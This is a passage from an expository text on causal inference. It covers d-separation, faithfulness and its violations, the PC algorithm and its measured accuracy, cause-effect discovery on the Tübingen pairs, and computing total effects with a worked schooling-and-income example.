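Adding income Y to the set undoes this by opening Z→Y←M, which explains the negative association between wealth and rank described earlier. Among people with the same schooling and income, their correlation is about −0.25. Adding the credit score S instead of income also opens the path, but the correlation is weaker, about −0.15, because S is only a noisy indicator of income. So controlling for more variables can create an association as well as remove one.

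The definition needs changes for graphs with feedback loops.

### What the rule guarantees

d-separation is *sound*: if C d-separates A and B, they are independent given C in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. It is also *complete*: if C does not d-separate them, at least one such distribution makes them dependent given C. No cleverer rule could therefore extract further independences from the graph alone.

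Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, which first appeared in 1995, proved that for every DAG over discrete variables, there is a single distribution in which all the independences that the graph implies hold and no others do. This is stronger than completeness in the sense above, which might require a different distribution for each dependence. Earlier work had established the stronger result for normally distributed variables.

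These theorems concern probabilities, but d-separation can also be characterized without probability. Zhang and colleagues define a notion of separation based on how values propagate through deterministic functions. They borrow the idea from computer security, where a program is secure if changing its secret input never changes its public output. They prove that this notion is equivalent to d-separation and check the proof by machine in the proof assistant Rocq.

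Soundness makes a graph testable. Shalizi considers the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that genes cause both smoking and lung disease, while smoking itself is harmless. In the corresponding graph, smoking also leaves tar in the lungs, and stress leads people to smoke. If the graph is right, tar and lung disease are independent given smoking, so finding them dependent given smoking would refute it. Fisher's graph and a rival in which tar causes lung disease both imply that stress and tar are independent given smoking, so confirming that independence would not favour Fisher's graph over the rival.

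### The converse: minimality and faithfulness

The Markov condition lets us infer independences from missing arrows. Learning a graph from data requires inferring missing arrows from independences, and the condition is too weak for that. A graph that joins every pair of variables implies no independences, so every distribution satisfies the Markov condition relative to it.

*Causal minimality* rules out superfluous arrows. A distribution is minimal with respect to a graph if it satisfies the Markov condition for that graph but not for any graph obtained by deleting arrows. Peters and colleagues show that, when the distribution has a density, this is equivalent to every variable depending on each of its parents given its other parents. An added arrow Z→M would fail this condition because rank is independent of wealth given schooling. The arrow in the earlier drug model also fails, because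 the recovery rate is the same with and without the drug.

*Faithfulness* is a stronger condition than minimality. It requires every independence in the distribution to correspond to a d-separation in the graph. Together with the Markov condition, it implies minimality. If an arrow could be deleted without violating the Markov condition, the two variables it joins would be independent given some set of other variables. Faithfulness would then require that set to d-separate them, but no set can d-separate two variables joined by an arrow.

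The standard case of minimality without faithfulness is a pair of cancelling paths. Leave wealth and the credit score out of the worked example and write

- X = U_X
- M = aX + U_M
- Y = bM + cX + U_Y.

Substituting for M gives Y = (a·b + c)X + bU_M + U_Y. If a·b + c = 0, X drops out of the equation, so schooling is independent of income even though the graph contains the arrow X→Y and the chain X→M→Y. This happens in the earlier cancelling version, where a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = −0.3.

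If the noise is normally distributed, the graph X→M←Y, in which income causes rank and no arrow connects schooling and income, fits this distribution perfectly. The distribution is faithful to this graph but not to the true one, so someone who assumes faithfulness will pick the wrong graph, however much data they have. Minimality holds for both graphs, so it cannot distinguish between them.

Determinism, like cancellation, can produce independences that the graph does not imply. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) describes two kinds. A variable that never changes transmits nothing, so its neighbours can be independent even though a path joins them. And if one variable is an exact copy of another, conditioning on the copy has the same effect as conditioning on the original. For instance, temperature in Celsius may affect both ice cream sales and visits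 to the beach. Sales and visits are then independent given the temperature in Fahrenheit, even though a Fahrenheit node that is only a child of the Celsius node blocks no path between them.

A noisy "exclusive or" can make each parent independent of its child without cancelling paths or determinism. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (Hourican and Quax, 2026) uses a version in which a third variable depends on two fair coins. It is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, with a 5% chance of error. Knowing one coin leaves the third variable at 50–50, whereas knowing both predicts it with 95% accuracy.

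### Are violations rare?

The usual defence of faithfulness, already mentioned for Eberhardt's models, is that parameters drawn at random have zero chance of cancelling exactly. In the cancelling case, the solutions to a·b + c = 0 form a surface with no volume in the three-dimensional space of coefficients.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that the parameters giving unfaithful distributions have zero volume in linear models with normal noise, and Meek proved the same for discrete variables. In Meek's proof, each independence the graph does not imply can hold only where some polynomial in the parameters equals zero. By completeness, the polynomial is not zero everywhere, so the solutions of this equation have zero volume. A graph has finitely many possible independences, so the solution sets together also have zero volume. Boeken and colleagues extend the result beyond these two families.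 They show that among all distributions satisfying the Markov condition for a given DAG, there are faithful ones arbitrarily close to every unfaithful one, and that a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful.

Meek saw that this defence is weak because *near*-violations can also hide arrows in a finite sample. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near-violations are in linear models with normal noise. They call a distribution λ-strong-faithful if every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. A partial correlation is the correlation between two variables after linear adjustment for others. For scale, with 10,000 observations the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.01.

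They generated random graphs with ten variables, each joined to two others on average, and drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. Nearly all the resulting distributions failed the condition at λ = 0.1, about 90% failed at λ = 0.01, and about 70% at λ = 0.001. Failures are so common because many correlations can violate the condition. Three variables have only 6 correlations and partial correlations, but ten have 45 pairs and 256 conditioning sets for each pair, or 11,520 in all. Each one that the graph doesn't force to zero is still exactly zero on some surface in the space of coefficients, and coefficients near any of these surfaces fail the condition.

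The shape of the graph matters a great deal. Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds on the proportion of failures, which for ten variables and λ = 0.01 come to:

| Skeleton | Lower bound on failures |
|---|---|
| Tree (a single path between any two variables) | 9% |
| One ring of ten variables | 37% |
| One source, eight mediators, one final effect | over 99.9% |

Excluding coefficients near zero from the simulations made failures much rarer in trees, where effects cannot cancel, but made almost no difference in the graphs with many mediators, since large effects can cancel as well as small ones.

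These figures depend on the uniform distribution of the coefficients, as Uhler and colleagues acknowledge. Coefficients concentrated near zero would produce more failures, and coefficients near ±1 would produce fewer. A distribution also counts as a failure if a single partial correlation is too small, so the figures don't show how many arrows a search would get wrong. Still, they seriously weaken the argument from zero volume, which gives no reassurance at any realistic sample size.

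### Systems that keep their balance

The argument from random coefficients also assumes that nothing has tuned them. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, opening a window lets in cold air and prompts a thermostat to turn up the heating, so the room's temperature stays the same. The window affects the temperature by two routes, yet is independent of it. A bigger window would let in more cold air, but the thermostat would respond with more heat. The coefficients therefore don't vary independently, and their exact balance is not a coincidence.

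Living things regulate themselves in a similar way. *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters* (Andersen, 2013) argues that mechanisms that maintain equilibrium in complex evolved systems are highly likely to violate faithfulness, and that near-violations cause the same problems for inference. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2020) makes the same point about control systems in general, which occur throughout the life and social sciences. Two variables in a control system can be directly connected and still have a correlation indistinguishable from zero.

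Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that such violations should be widespread and that the traditional defences don't cover them. Weinberger's example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. But Weinberger denies that this undermines causal inference, because models at different time scales can each represent the relevant dependences correctly. This seems right for the thermostat, because someone who records the temperature every few seconds may see it dip before the heating catches up. The argument is less helpful to a researcher who has only one measurement per day.

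### Weaker assumptions

Another response is to assume less than full faithfulness. *Causal Razors* (2023) traces one of the earliest such proposals to Ramsey and colleagues in 2006, who separated out two parts of faithfulness. *Adjacency-faithfulness* requires any two joined variables to be dependent given every set of other variables. *Orientation-faithfulness* applies when A and C are both joined to B but not to each other. It requires A and C to be dependent given every set that includes B if B is a collider, and given every set that excludes B if B is not a collider.

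Suppose schooling affects income only through rank and through a taste for low-paid work, and the two effects cancel. Schooling and income are then independent without conditioning. This violates orientation-faithfulness, although every pair of variables joined by an edge remains dependent. *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* (2022) explains that violations of this kind are detectable because the distribution is not faithful to any DAG. A cautious algorithm can then leave the affected edges undirected.

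The *sparsest Markov representation* assumption also handles this case. *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) defines it as requiring the true graph to have fewer arrows than any other graph that satisfies the Markov condition, except those that imply the same independences. The assumption is strictly weaker than faithfulness when there are no hidden variables, but it may not be when there are, according to *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026).

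Neither approach works in the original case, where a·b + c = 0. X and Y are independent there even though an arrow joins them, which violates adjacency-faithfulness, and the wrong graph has only two arrows while the correct one has three.

*K-triangle-faithfulness* addresses near-violations of faithfulness without requiring every arrow to be strong. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) says that it restricts only conditional correlations within triangles of joined variables, and only where the arrow in question isn't weak. The drawback, as Uhler and colleagues note, is that the method sometimes returns "undecidable".

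Kugler and colleagues question whether faithfulness should be the default. They compare it with *covariance-faithfulness*, which requires partial correlations to be zero exactly where the graph has a d-separation. The two coincide for normally distributed variables, but in general neither implies the other. In one of their examples, X₂ = X₁ + N₂ and X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃, with independent, non-normal noise of equal variance. X₂ and X₃ are uncorrelated but still dependent, so faithfulness holds and covariance-faithfulness fails. The classical zero-volume argument for linear normal models supports both equally, and Kugler and colleagues see no principled reason for the field to prefer faithfulness.

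Hourican and Quax address the "exclusive or" problem with an assumption, developed by Marx and colleagues in 2021, that allows a link to be based on the joint influence of two variables. They changed a standard search at the two stages where it discards links. With 10,000 observations, the search recovered both parents in all 20 samples when they made both changes and in none when they made only one, but the version with both changes also added false links. The weaker assumption also leaves more ambiguity, since any of the three variables could be the collider. Their alternative method keeps all three graphs as candidates, but none of its 400 searches with twelve or twenty variables had finished when they stopped counting.

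Knowing the order of the variables in time resolves much of this. If every combination of values has positive probability, exactly one minimal graph fits a given order. In that graph, an arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one. This requires causal minimality but not faithfulness. In the cancelling case, knowing that schooling comes before rank and rank before income is enough to identify the arrow from schooling to income, because among people of equal rank, income still falls by 0.3 for each unit of schooling.

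## How the skeleton is defined and found

A researcher can learn part of a causal graph from data without knowing the order of events. The easiest part to learn is the *skeleton*, the graph that remains after deleting the arrowheads. It shows which pairs of variables have an arrow between them, but not which way the arrow points. The skeleton of the worked example has seven edges: Z–X, Z–Y, X–M, X–Y, M–Y, X–S and Y–S. Some authors use "causal skeleton" more loosely for the whole DAG, including the arrowheads, to distinguish it from the functions in the equations.

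### When two variables are joined

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, proved that two variables are joined by an edge exactly when no set of other variables d-separates them. They also proved that if the combined set of the two variables' parents does not d-separate them, no other set does, so there is no need to try every set.

Half of the proof is immediate because an edge between A and B is a path with no intermediate node to condition on, so no set can block it.

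For the other half, suppose A and B are not joined, but some path between them is still open after conditioning on every parent of either one.

1. The path cannot leave A through one of A's parents, because that parent would be a non-collider in the conditioning set and would block it. So the path starts with an arrow out of A. By the same reasoning, its other end has an arrow out of B.
2. Since the arrows at both ends point inwards, the path must contain a collider. Let C be the collider nearest to A. The arrows run from A to C, so C is a descendant of A.
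3. The path is open at C only if C or one of its descendants is in the conditioning set, which contains only parents of A and B. So C is an ancestor of A or B. It can't be an ancestor of A, since that would create a cycle, so it is an ancestor of B. Hence A is an ancestor of B.
4. The same argument from the other end makes B an ancestor of A. The graph would then contain a cycle, which a DAG cannot have, so no open path exists.

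In the worked example, the combined parent set of wealth and rank contains only schooling, and {X} separates Z from M. For the pairs Z–S and M–S, the combined parent set is {X, Y}. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, note that the parents of one of the two variables are always enough. At least one of the two is not an ancestor of the other, so by the local Markov condition it is independent of the other given its own parents.

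The result concerns d-separation in a graph, but data only show independences. Sadeghi and Soo (2022), in *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning*, therefore define a second skeleton, that of a distribution, which joins two variables if they are dependent given every set of other variables. If the Markov condition holds, every edge in this skeleton is also in the graph's, though the graph's may have more. If faithfulness also holds, the two skeletons are identical. In the earlier cancelling case, faithfulness fails and the distribution's skeleton has no edge between schooling and income.

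### Which graphs are equivalent

DAGs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. Verma and Pearl proved that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same *v-structures*. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point into the same node from two nodes that are not joined to each other.

The simplest case is a graph with one arrow. Because P(a)P(b | a) = P(b)P(a | b), the probabilities that specify A→B also determine those that specify B→A, so both graphs fit exactly the same distributions. The same identity lets us reverse the first arrow of the chain A→B→C to get the fork A←B→C, but it does not let us turn the chain into the collider A→B←C.

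V-structures can be recovered from separating sets. Suppose A and B are not joined to each other but are both joined to C. If C is a collider between them, it belongs to no set that separates A and B; otherwise it belongs to every such set. Checking whether C is in any one separating set therefore shows whether the three nodes form a v-structure.

The worked example has only one v-structure, Z→Y←M. Schooling and income both point into the credit score, but X→S←Y is not a v-structure because X and Y are joined to each other. Reversing Z→X leaves the skeleton and the v-structure unchanged, so the new graph is equivalent. Reversing Y→S gives a graph that is not equivalent, because S→Y and Z→Y would form a new v-structure.

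### A graph that looks similar

The *conditional independence graph* joins two variables whenever they are dependent given *all* the others. Finding it takes only one test per pair, but it usually has more edges than the skeleton. In the worked example, it also joins wealth and rank, whose partial correlation given schooling, income and credit score is about −0.25 because income is a collider.

Loh and Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, give a formula for linear models that shows where this number comes from. In the inverse covariance matrix, a zero entry for a pair of variables means that their partial correlation given all the other variables is zero. If all noise variances are 1, the entry for a pair is minus the coefficient on the arrow between them plus, for each common child, the product of the two coefficients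 on the arrows into that child.

Z and M have no arrow between them and share one child, Y, so their entry is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A variable's diagonal entry is 1 plus the squares of the coefficients on its outgoing arrows, which gives 1 + 1² + 0.8² = 2.64 for Z and 1 + 0.6² = 1.36 for M. Their partial correlation is −0.48/√(2.64 × 1.36) ≈ −0.25.

According to the formula, an entry can be nonzero only if an arrow joins the two variables or they have a child in common. Drawing an edge for each such pair gives the *moralised graph*, named for "marrying" the parents of each child. In the worked example, this graph has eight edges, the skeleton's seven plus Z–M.

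Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, point out that the conditional independence graph contains the skeleton under faithfulness. Without faithfulness, the graph may miss some of the skeleton's edges. For example, the entry for schooling and rank is −0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.26. If the coefficient on X→M were 0.24 instead of 0.5, the entry would be zero and the graph would omit a real edge.

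### The PC algorithm

Testing every conditioning set for every pair quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs, each with 262,144 possible conditioning sets, or about 50 million tests in total. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced the PC algorithm, named after their first names, in 1991. It needs far fewer tests if the true graph is sparse.

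The algorithm starts by joining every pair of variables with an edge. It then tests each pair for independence, first without conditioning, then conditioning on one other variable, then on two, and so on, and deletes the pair's edge as soon as it finds an independence. It draws the conditioning sets only from the current neighbours of one of the two variables. This is safe because, as long as the tests are correct, the algorithm never deletes a true edge, so a variable's parents always remain among its neighbours.

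With perfect knowledge of the independences, the worked example goes as follows:

| Variables conditioned on | Edges deleted | Edges left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 |
| One | Z–M, given X | 9 |
| Two | Z–S and M–S, both given X and Y | 7 |
| Three | None | 7 |

The first round removes no edges because all five variables are correlated with one another. The weakest correlation is 0.41, between wealth and rank. After the last round, no variable has enough neighbours for a larger conditioning set, so the algorithm stops with the correct skeleton.

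It then uses the separating sets to find directions.

1. Income is a neighbour of both wealth and rank but isn't in their separating set {X}, so Z→Y←M. Schooling is in that set, so it is not a collider between them.
2. The edge Y–S must be Y→S, since S→Y would create a new v-structure with Z→Y.
3. The edge X–Y must be X→Y. If it were Y→X, avoiding cycles would require both Z→X and M→X, which would make schooling a collider between wealth and rank.
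4. The edge X–S must be X→S, since S→X would complete the cycle X→Y→S→X.

That settles five of the seven arrows. The directions of Z–X and X–M remain open, except that they can't both point into X. The equivalence class therefore contains three DAGs, which differ only in this part:

- Z→X→M
- Z←X→M
- Z←X←M

The first is the true graph, but independences alone can't single it out, however much observational data there is. Knowing that a family's wealth comes before a child's schooling is enough to complete the graph. It gives Z→X, and X→M then follows because X is not a collider.

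### How a strong arrow can vanish

With real data, PC uses statistical tests instead of perfect knowledge. It deletes an edge if even one test fails to detect dependence, however clearly the other tests detect it.

The arrow from schooling to rank has a coefficient of 0.5, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.58. But their partial correlation given the credit score is about 0.02. The credit score is an effect of both variables, so conditioning on it creates a negative association that almost cancels the positive effect of schooling on rank.

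For normally distributed variables, Kalisch and Bühlmann use a standard test based on Fisher's z-transform. Given an estimated partial correlation r, a sample of n and k variables in the conditioning set, a 5% test detects dependence if

√(n − k − 3) × |½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r))| > 1.96.

With r = 0.022 and k = 1, the left side reaches 1.96 at about n = 8,000, so the edge is more likely than not to survive this one test only above that sample size. With 1,000 observations, it survives in only about 11% of samples. Even at a more lenient 20% significance level, a 50% chance of surviving takes about 3,400 observations.

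If only this test gives the wrong result, the algorithm still draws M→Y correctly, but the graph shows schooling as having no effect on rank. In other cases an error about an edge also produces wrong arrowheads. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of such tests, mistakes in the tests can spread through the v-structures to the remaining arrows.

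 The same survey, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, adds that PC becomes impractically slow when the true graph is dense.

### Measured accuracy

*Precision* and *recall* measure the quality of an estimated skeleton. Precision is the share of its edges that are real, and recall is the share of real edges that it contains.

Kalisch and Bühlmann proved that, for normally distributed data from a sparse graph, PC's probability of recovering the exact skeleton approaches 1 as the sample grows, even if the number of variables grows much faster than the sample size. The proof assumes faithfulness and requires that the nonzero partial correlations not shrink too quickly. The tests must also become stricter as the sample grows because, as *PAIR-CI* (2026) notes, false edges do not disappear if the test level stays fixed. In the worked example, testing at the 5%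 level whether wealth and rank are independent given schooling wrongly detects dependence in 5% of samples, whatever their size.

In Kalisch and Bühlmann's simulations, 91% of the edges the PC algorithm found were real, a much higher share than for two methods that search for the best-scoring graph. Kalisch and Bühlmann preferred a small set of reliable edges to a fuller set with many false ones.

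Dense graphs are harder for the PC algorithm to recover. Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, simulated graphs of ten variables, each joined to seven others on average. PC missed up to 40% of the true edges, even with large samples and lenient tests. The data came from linear equations with normal noise and no hidden common causes, which are close to ideal conditions for the algorithm.

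Measurement error, by contrast, adds false edges. Suppose a survey records schooling with an error whose variance equals that of schooling itself. Conditioning on recorded schooling then only partly blocks the path Z→X→M, and wealth and rank keep a partial correlation of about 0.26, which would be 0 if schooling were recorded without error. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) tested a version of PC on data from 50 simulated graphs with measurement noise. At one noise level, precision was 0.733 and recall was 0.915. Correcting for the noise raised precision to 0.975 but lowered recall to 0.789, because the correction also removed weak true edges.

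Results on real data are worse. A common benchmark, published by Sachs and colleagues in 2005, contains measurements of proteins that signal to one another inside cells. In *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025), PC had a precision of 45.0% and a recall of 56.9% on resampled versions of these data. Some of the disagreement may arise because the reference graph contains a cycle, which no DAG can reproduce.

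A newer approach trains a model on simulated datasets whose graphs are known. In *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024) keep PC's two stages but replace its fixed rules with trained classifiers, one for edges and one for v-structures. They simulate training data tailored to the dataset being analyzed. Their method relies on both experimental and observational data.

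*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents a neural network that takes only observational data and produces a graph in one step. Across 14 real and partly simulated datasets, it had a better average skeleton score than 18 other methods. For directed edges, it scored 0.531, where 1 is perfect, and the runner-up scored 0.516. The best of these methods is therefore still far from recovering whole graphs reliably.

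### Order dependence

PC's output can also depend on the order of the columns in the dataset, which has no scientific meaning. When PC deletes an edge, it shortens two variables' lists of neighbours, which changes the conditioning sets available for later tests. This makes no difference if every test is correct, but in practice one early mistake can lead to others, and which mistakes occur depends on the column order.

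Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast organisms, using 25 random orderings of the genes. Each run found about 5,000 edges. Of these, about 1,500 appeared under every ordering, while about 2,000 appeared under half of the orderings or fewer. Colombo and Maathuis then used the graphs to predict which genes have large effects on which others, and compared the predictions with experiments that had disabled individual genes. Graphs from some orderings gave much better predictions than a previously published analysis of the same data, and graphs from others did no better than guessing.

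Their remedy, PC-stable, updates the lists of neighbours only after finishing all the tests with conditioning sets of a given size. This makes the skeleton independent of the column order, but it does not make the individual tests more accurate. PC-stable has become standard.

### The case for keeping more edges

How much a missing edge matters depends on what the graph is for. Malinsky contrasts a geneticist screening thousands of genes for a few promising experiments, who mainly wants to avoid false edges, with an epidemiologist who needs a graph to estimate one particular effect. For the epidemiologist, a missing edge is more dangerous because it can hide the need to adjust for a variable. If a DAG contains all the true arrows and some extra ones, any valid adjustment set in that DAG is also valid in the true one. The extra arrows may make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias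 it.

PC treats independence as the default and keeps an edge only if the data provide evidence against it. Malinsky's version instead assumes that the partial correlation is at least some threshold δ in size, and deletes the edge only if the data provide evidence that it is smaller. In one simulated example with 30 true edges out of a possible 45, ordinary PC kept 19 edges and Malinsky's version kept 38. Effect estimates based on the revised graphs were also closer to those based on the true graph.

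However, the revised test can keep false edges no matter how large the sample. The simulations used thresholds that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, as fast as the sampling error. The largest was 2/√n. In the worked example, wealth and rank are independent given schooling, but with the 2/√n threshold the test deletes their edge only if the estimated partial correlation is within about 0.36 standard errors of zero, which happens in about 28% of samples. Keeping false edges may be acceptable when estimating one effect, but it makes the test a poor way to find out whether wealth affects rank directly. A fixed threshold, which Malinsky also considers, avoids this problem but requires a judgement about which associations are too small to matter.

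### Two variables alone

Two variables cannot form a v-structure, so X→Y and Y→X are always equivalent. Peters and colleagues call telling cause from effect in this case perhaps "the most fundamental and the least realistic" problem in the field. Solving it requires assumptions about the equations or the noise, and most methods also assume that the two variables have no hidden common cause.

*Additive-noise* methods assume that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise. They fit the data in both directions and choose the direction in which the residuals are independent of the predictor. Wealth and schooling in the worked example show why this can work. The example specifies only the mean and variance of the noise, so U_Z and U_X can each be −1 or 1 with equal probability. Schooling X = Z + U_X is then −2, 0 or 2.

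In the true direction, subtracting wealth from schooling leaves U_X, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability whatever the family's wealth. In the reverse direction, the best prediction of wealth from schooling is 0.5X. This prediction is exact when schooling is 2 or −2, but 1 too high or 1 too low when schooling is 0. The size of the error depends on schooling, so the reverse model fails, and no other function of schooling would fix this.

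However, if the equations are linear and both noise terms are normally distributed, the residuals are independent of the predictor in both directions, so the method can't identify the causal direction. It usually can in other linear cases, and in nonlinear cases even with normal noise.

Assuming that all noise variances are equal, as they are in the worked example, also breaks the tie. Loh and Bühlmann proved that in a linear model the true DAG then has the smallest total prediction error. For wealth and schooling, the total is 1 + 1 = 2 in the true direction and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 in the reverse. A researcher who knew the variances were equal could therefore identify all seven arrows, even with normal noise. But this is hard to know. Recording schooling in months instead of years would change its noise variance and could change the answer.

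A third group of methods compares how many bits it takes to describe the data in each direction. These methods assume that describing the cause and then how it produces the effect should take fewer bits than the reverse (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026, *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*).

### Results on the Tübingen pairs

The usual test for these methods is the Tübingen collection, which according to *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) is the only widely accepted real-world dataset for the problem. It has 108 pairs of variables from fields such as biology, climate science and economics, with causal directions based on expert knowledge. Guessing would get about half of the directions right.

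When Mooij and colleagues published their study of the collection in 2016, one of their six additive-noise approaches reached about 70% and the others 40–60%, according to *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025), whose own method reached 66.3%. Two studies from 2026 reran older methods under common rules. One is by Brogueira and Figueiredo, and the other is a working paper, Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*:

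| Method | Brogueira and Figueiredo | Stienstra |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE (description length) | 73.3% | 77.2% |
| RECI (size of regression errors) | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| IGCI (shape of the distributions) | 60.9% | 54.5% or 66.1%, depending on settings |
| Additive noise | 60.4% | not tested |

SLOPE dates from 2017 and had a published accuracy of 82.4%. Stienstra found that most of the difference came from the published figure leaving out pairs for which the method gave no answer. Stienstra also tested a method that uses an ordinary file-compression program. It sorts each variable by the other and picks the direction that compresses better, with no settings fitted to data. It scored 74.7%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 85%. With so few pairs, differences of a few points between methods mean little, and there is no clear sign of progress since 2016.

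It is also unclear what the successful methods detect. In Brogueira and Figueiredo's tests on simulated pairs with additive noise, SLOPE was right only 18% of the time, far worse than guessing. LCUBE got all of those pairs right but only 58.9% of the real ones. One possible explanation for success on the Tübingen pairs is that their causes tend to take fewer distinct values than their effects, which could help a method for reasons unrelated to causation. This can't be the whole explanation, because Brogueira and Figueiredo's own method still performed well on pairs where both variables take many values. A direction inferred from two variables alone is still weak evidence compared with an experiment or knowledge of which came first.

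## The total effect of one variable on another

Even a complete graph does not show how much income would change if schooling changed. Pearl defines the causal effect of X on Y as a family of distributions, P(y | do(x)), one for each value x. Each is the distribution of Y when the equation for X is replaced with X = x. If the noise in the worked example is normal, income under do(X = x) is also normal, with mean 0.7x and variance 2.

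In most studies, researchers want a single number, usually the *average effect*, which is the difference in means E(Y | do(x′)) − E(Y | do(x)). If schooling is measured in years, the average effect of an extra year is 0.7. For the hypothetical drug described earlier, the average effect on survival is 25% − 40% = −15 percentage points.

A difference in means can miss an effect. For example, a reform that made incomes more unequal without changing their mean would have an average effect of zero. Researchers can compare other features of the two distributions, such as their medians, but Wang and colleagues warn that a difference in medians may not equal the effect on any person.

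### Deleting a factor

If the noise terms are independent, the graph and the distribution of passive data are enough to compute P(y | do(x)) without knowing the equations.

As in a causal Bayesian network, the intervention deletes the factor for X from the Markov factorisation. The other factors stay as they were, because the equations and noise behind them have not changed. What remains is the *truncated factorisation*:

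P(z, m, y, s | do(x)) = P(z) P(m | x) P(y | x, m, z) P(s | x, y).

According to Wang and colleagues, James Robins introduced the formula in 1986 as the "g-formula". Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines later rediscovered it as the "manipulation theorem".

Conditioning on X = x keeps the factor P(x | z) and divides the whole product by P(x). Since P(z) P(x | z) / P(x) = P(z | x), the result is

P(z, m, y, s | x) = P(z | x) P(m | x) P(y | x, m, z) P(s | x, y).

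The two products differ only in the first factor. Summing over rank and credit score, and then over wealth, gives

- P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)
- P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. P(y | do(x)) averages over the distribution of family wealth in the whole population, while P(y | x) averages over its distribution among people with schooling x. For a variable without parents, intervening and conditioning give the same result. For example, a one-unit increase in family wealth raises income by 1.5, which is also the average difference in income between families one unit apart in wealth.

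Peters and colleagues apply both formulas to a 1986 study of 700 patients with kidney stones:

| Treatment | Recovered, small stones | Recovered, large stones | Recovered, all who had it | Predicted if everyone had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 93% of 87 | 73% of 263 | 78% | 83.2% |
| Surgery through a small puncture | 87% of 270 | 69% of 80 | 83% | 78.2% |

Open surgery did better for both sizes of stone but worse overall, because it was used mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. The last column is calculated using the same mix of patients for both treatments, 357 with small stones and 343 with large ones. Open surgery then goes from five points worse to five points better. This calculation assumes that stone size is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. The original difference is also too small to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

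### From 1.1 to 0.7

People with one more year of schooling have incomes 1.1 higher on average, but setting schooling one year higher raises income by only 0.7. The other 0.4 comes from family wealth. As noted earlier, someone with an extra year of schooling comes, on average, from a family 0.5 units richer, and each unit of wealth directly adds 0.8 to income (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4).

Sewall Wright found a path rule for each of the two numbers. For the effect in a linear model, multiply the coefficients along each directed path from X to Y, then add the products. *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) treats this sum as an equivalent definition of the total effect in linear models. Two directed paths lead from schooling to income, X→Y and X→M→Y, so the effect is

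0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

The rule follows from substituting the equations into one another, as in the earlier calculation that dropped rank from the model. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) calls 0.4 the direct effect and the remaining 0.3 the indirect effect. This split is harder to define in nonlinear models.

The rule also explains the change in credit score for the person in the first table of the worked example. Lowering that person's schooling from 2 to 1 lowered the score by 1.7, from 5 to 3.3. The three directed paths from schooling to credit score contribute 1, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.7.

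Wright's rule for correlations, which *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs* (2019) restates, adds up *every* path without a collider, including those that run against the arrows. It applies after rescaling each variable to have variance 1. Converting the products back to the original units splits the 1.1 in the same way:

| Path | Contribution to the correlation | Contribution to the 1.1 | Contribution to the effect |
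|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X→M→Y | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| X←Z→Y | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0 |
| X→S←Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.77 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The rule for effects holds even when the noise terms are correlated. If a hidden factor gave U_X and U_Y a covariance of 0.5, the observed difference per year of schooling would grow from 1.1 to 1.35, while the effect would stay at 0.7. Pearl emphasises that correlated noise can make a structural coefficient harder to estimate but does not change its meaning.

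Pearl was arguing against the statistician Michael Sobel, who wrote in 2008 that structural parameters should not in general be interpreted as effects, even in randomised studies. Pearl is right if the equation is structural, because the derivation uses only the definition of an intervention. But the equation a sociologist has fitted to survey data may not be structural.

### Without linear equations

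In nonlinear models, an effect is generally not a single coefficient. Suppose rank is 0.5X² + U_M instead of 0.5X + U_M. Average income under do(X = x) is then 0.4x + 0.3x². Raising x from 0 to 1 adds 0.7, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds 1.3, so the effect of a year of schooling depends on the starting point.

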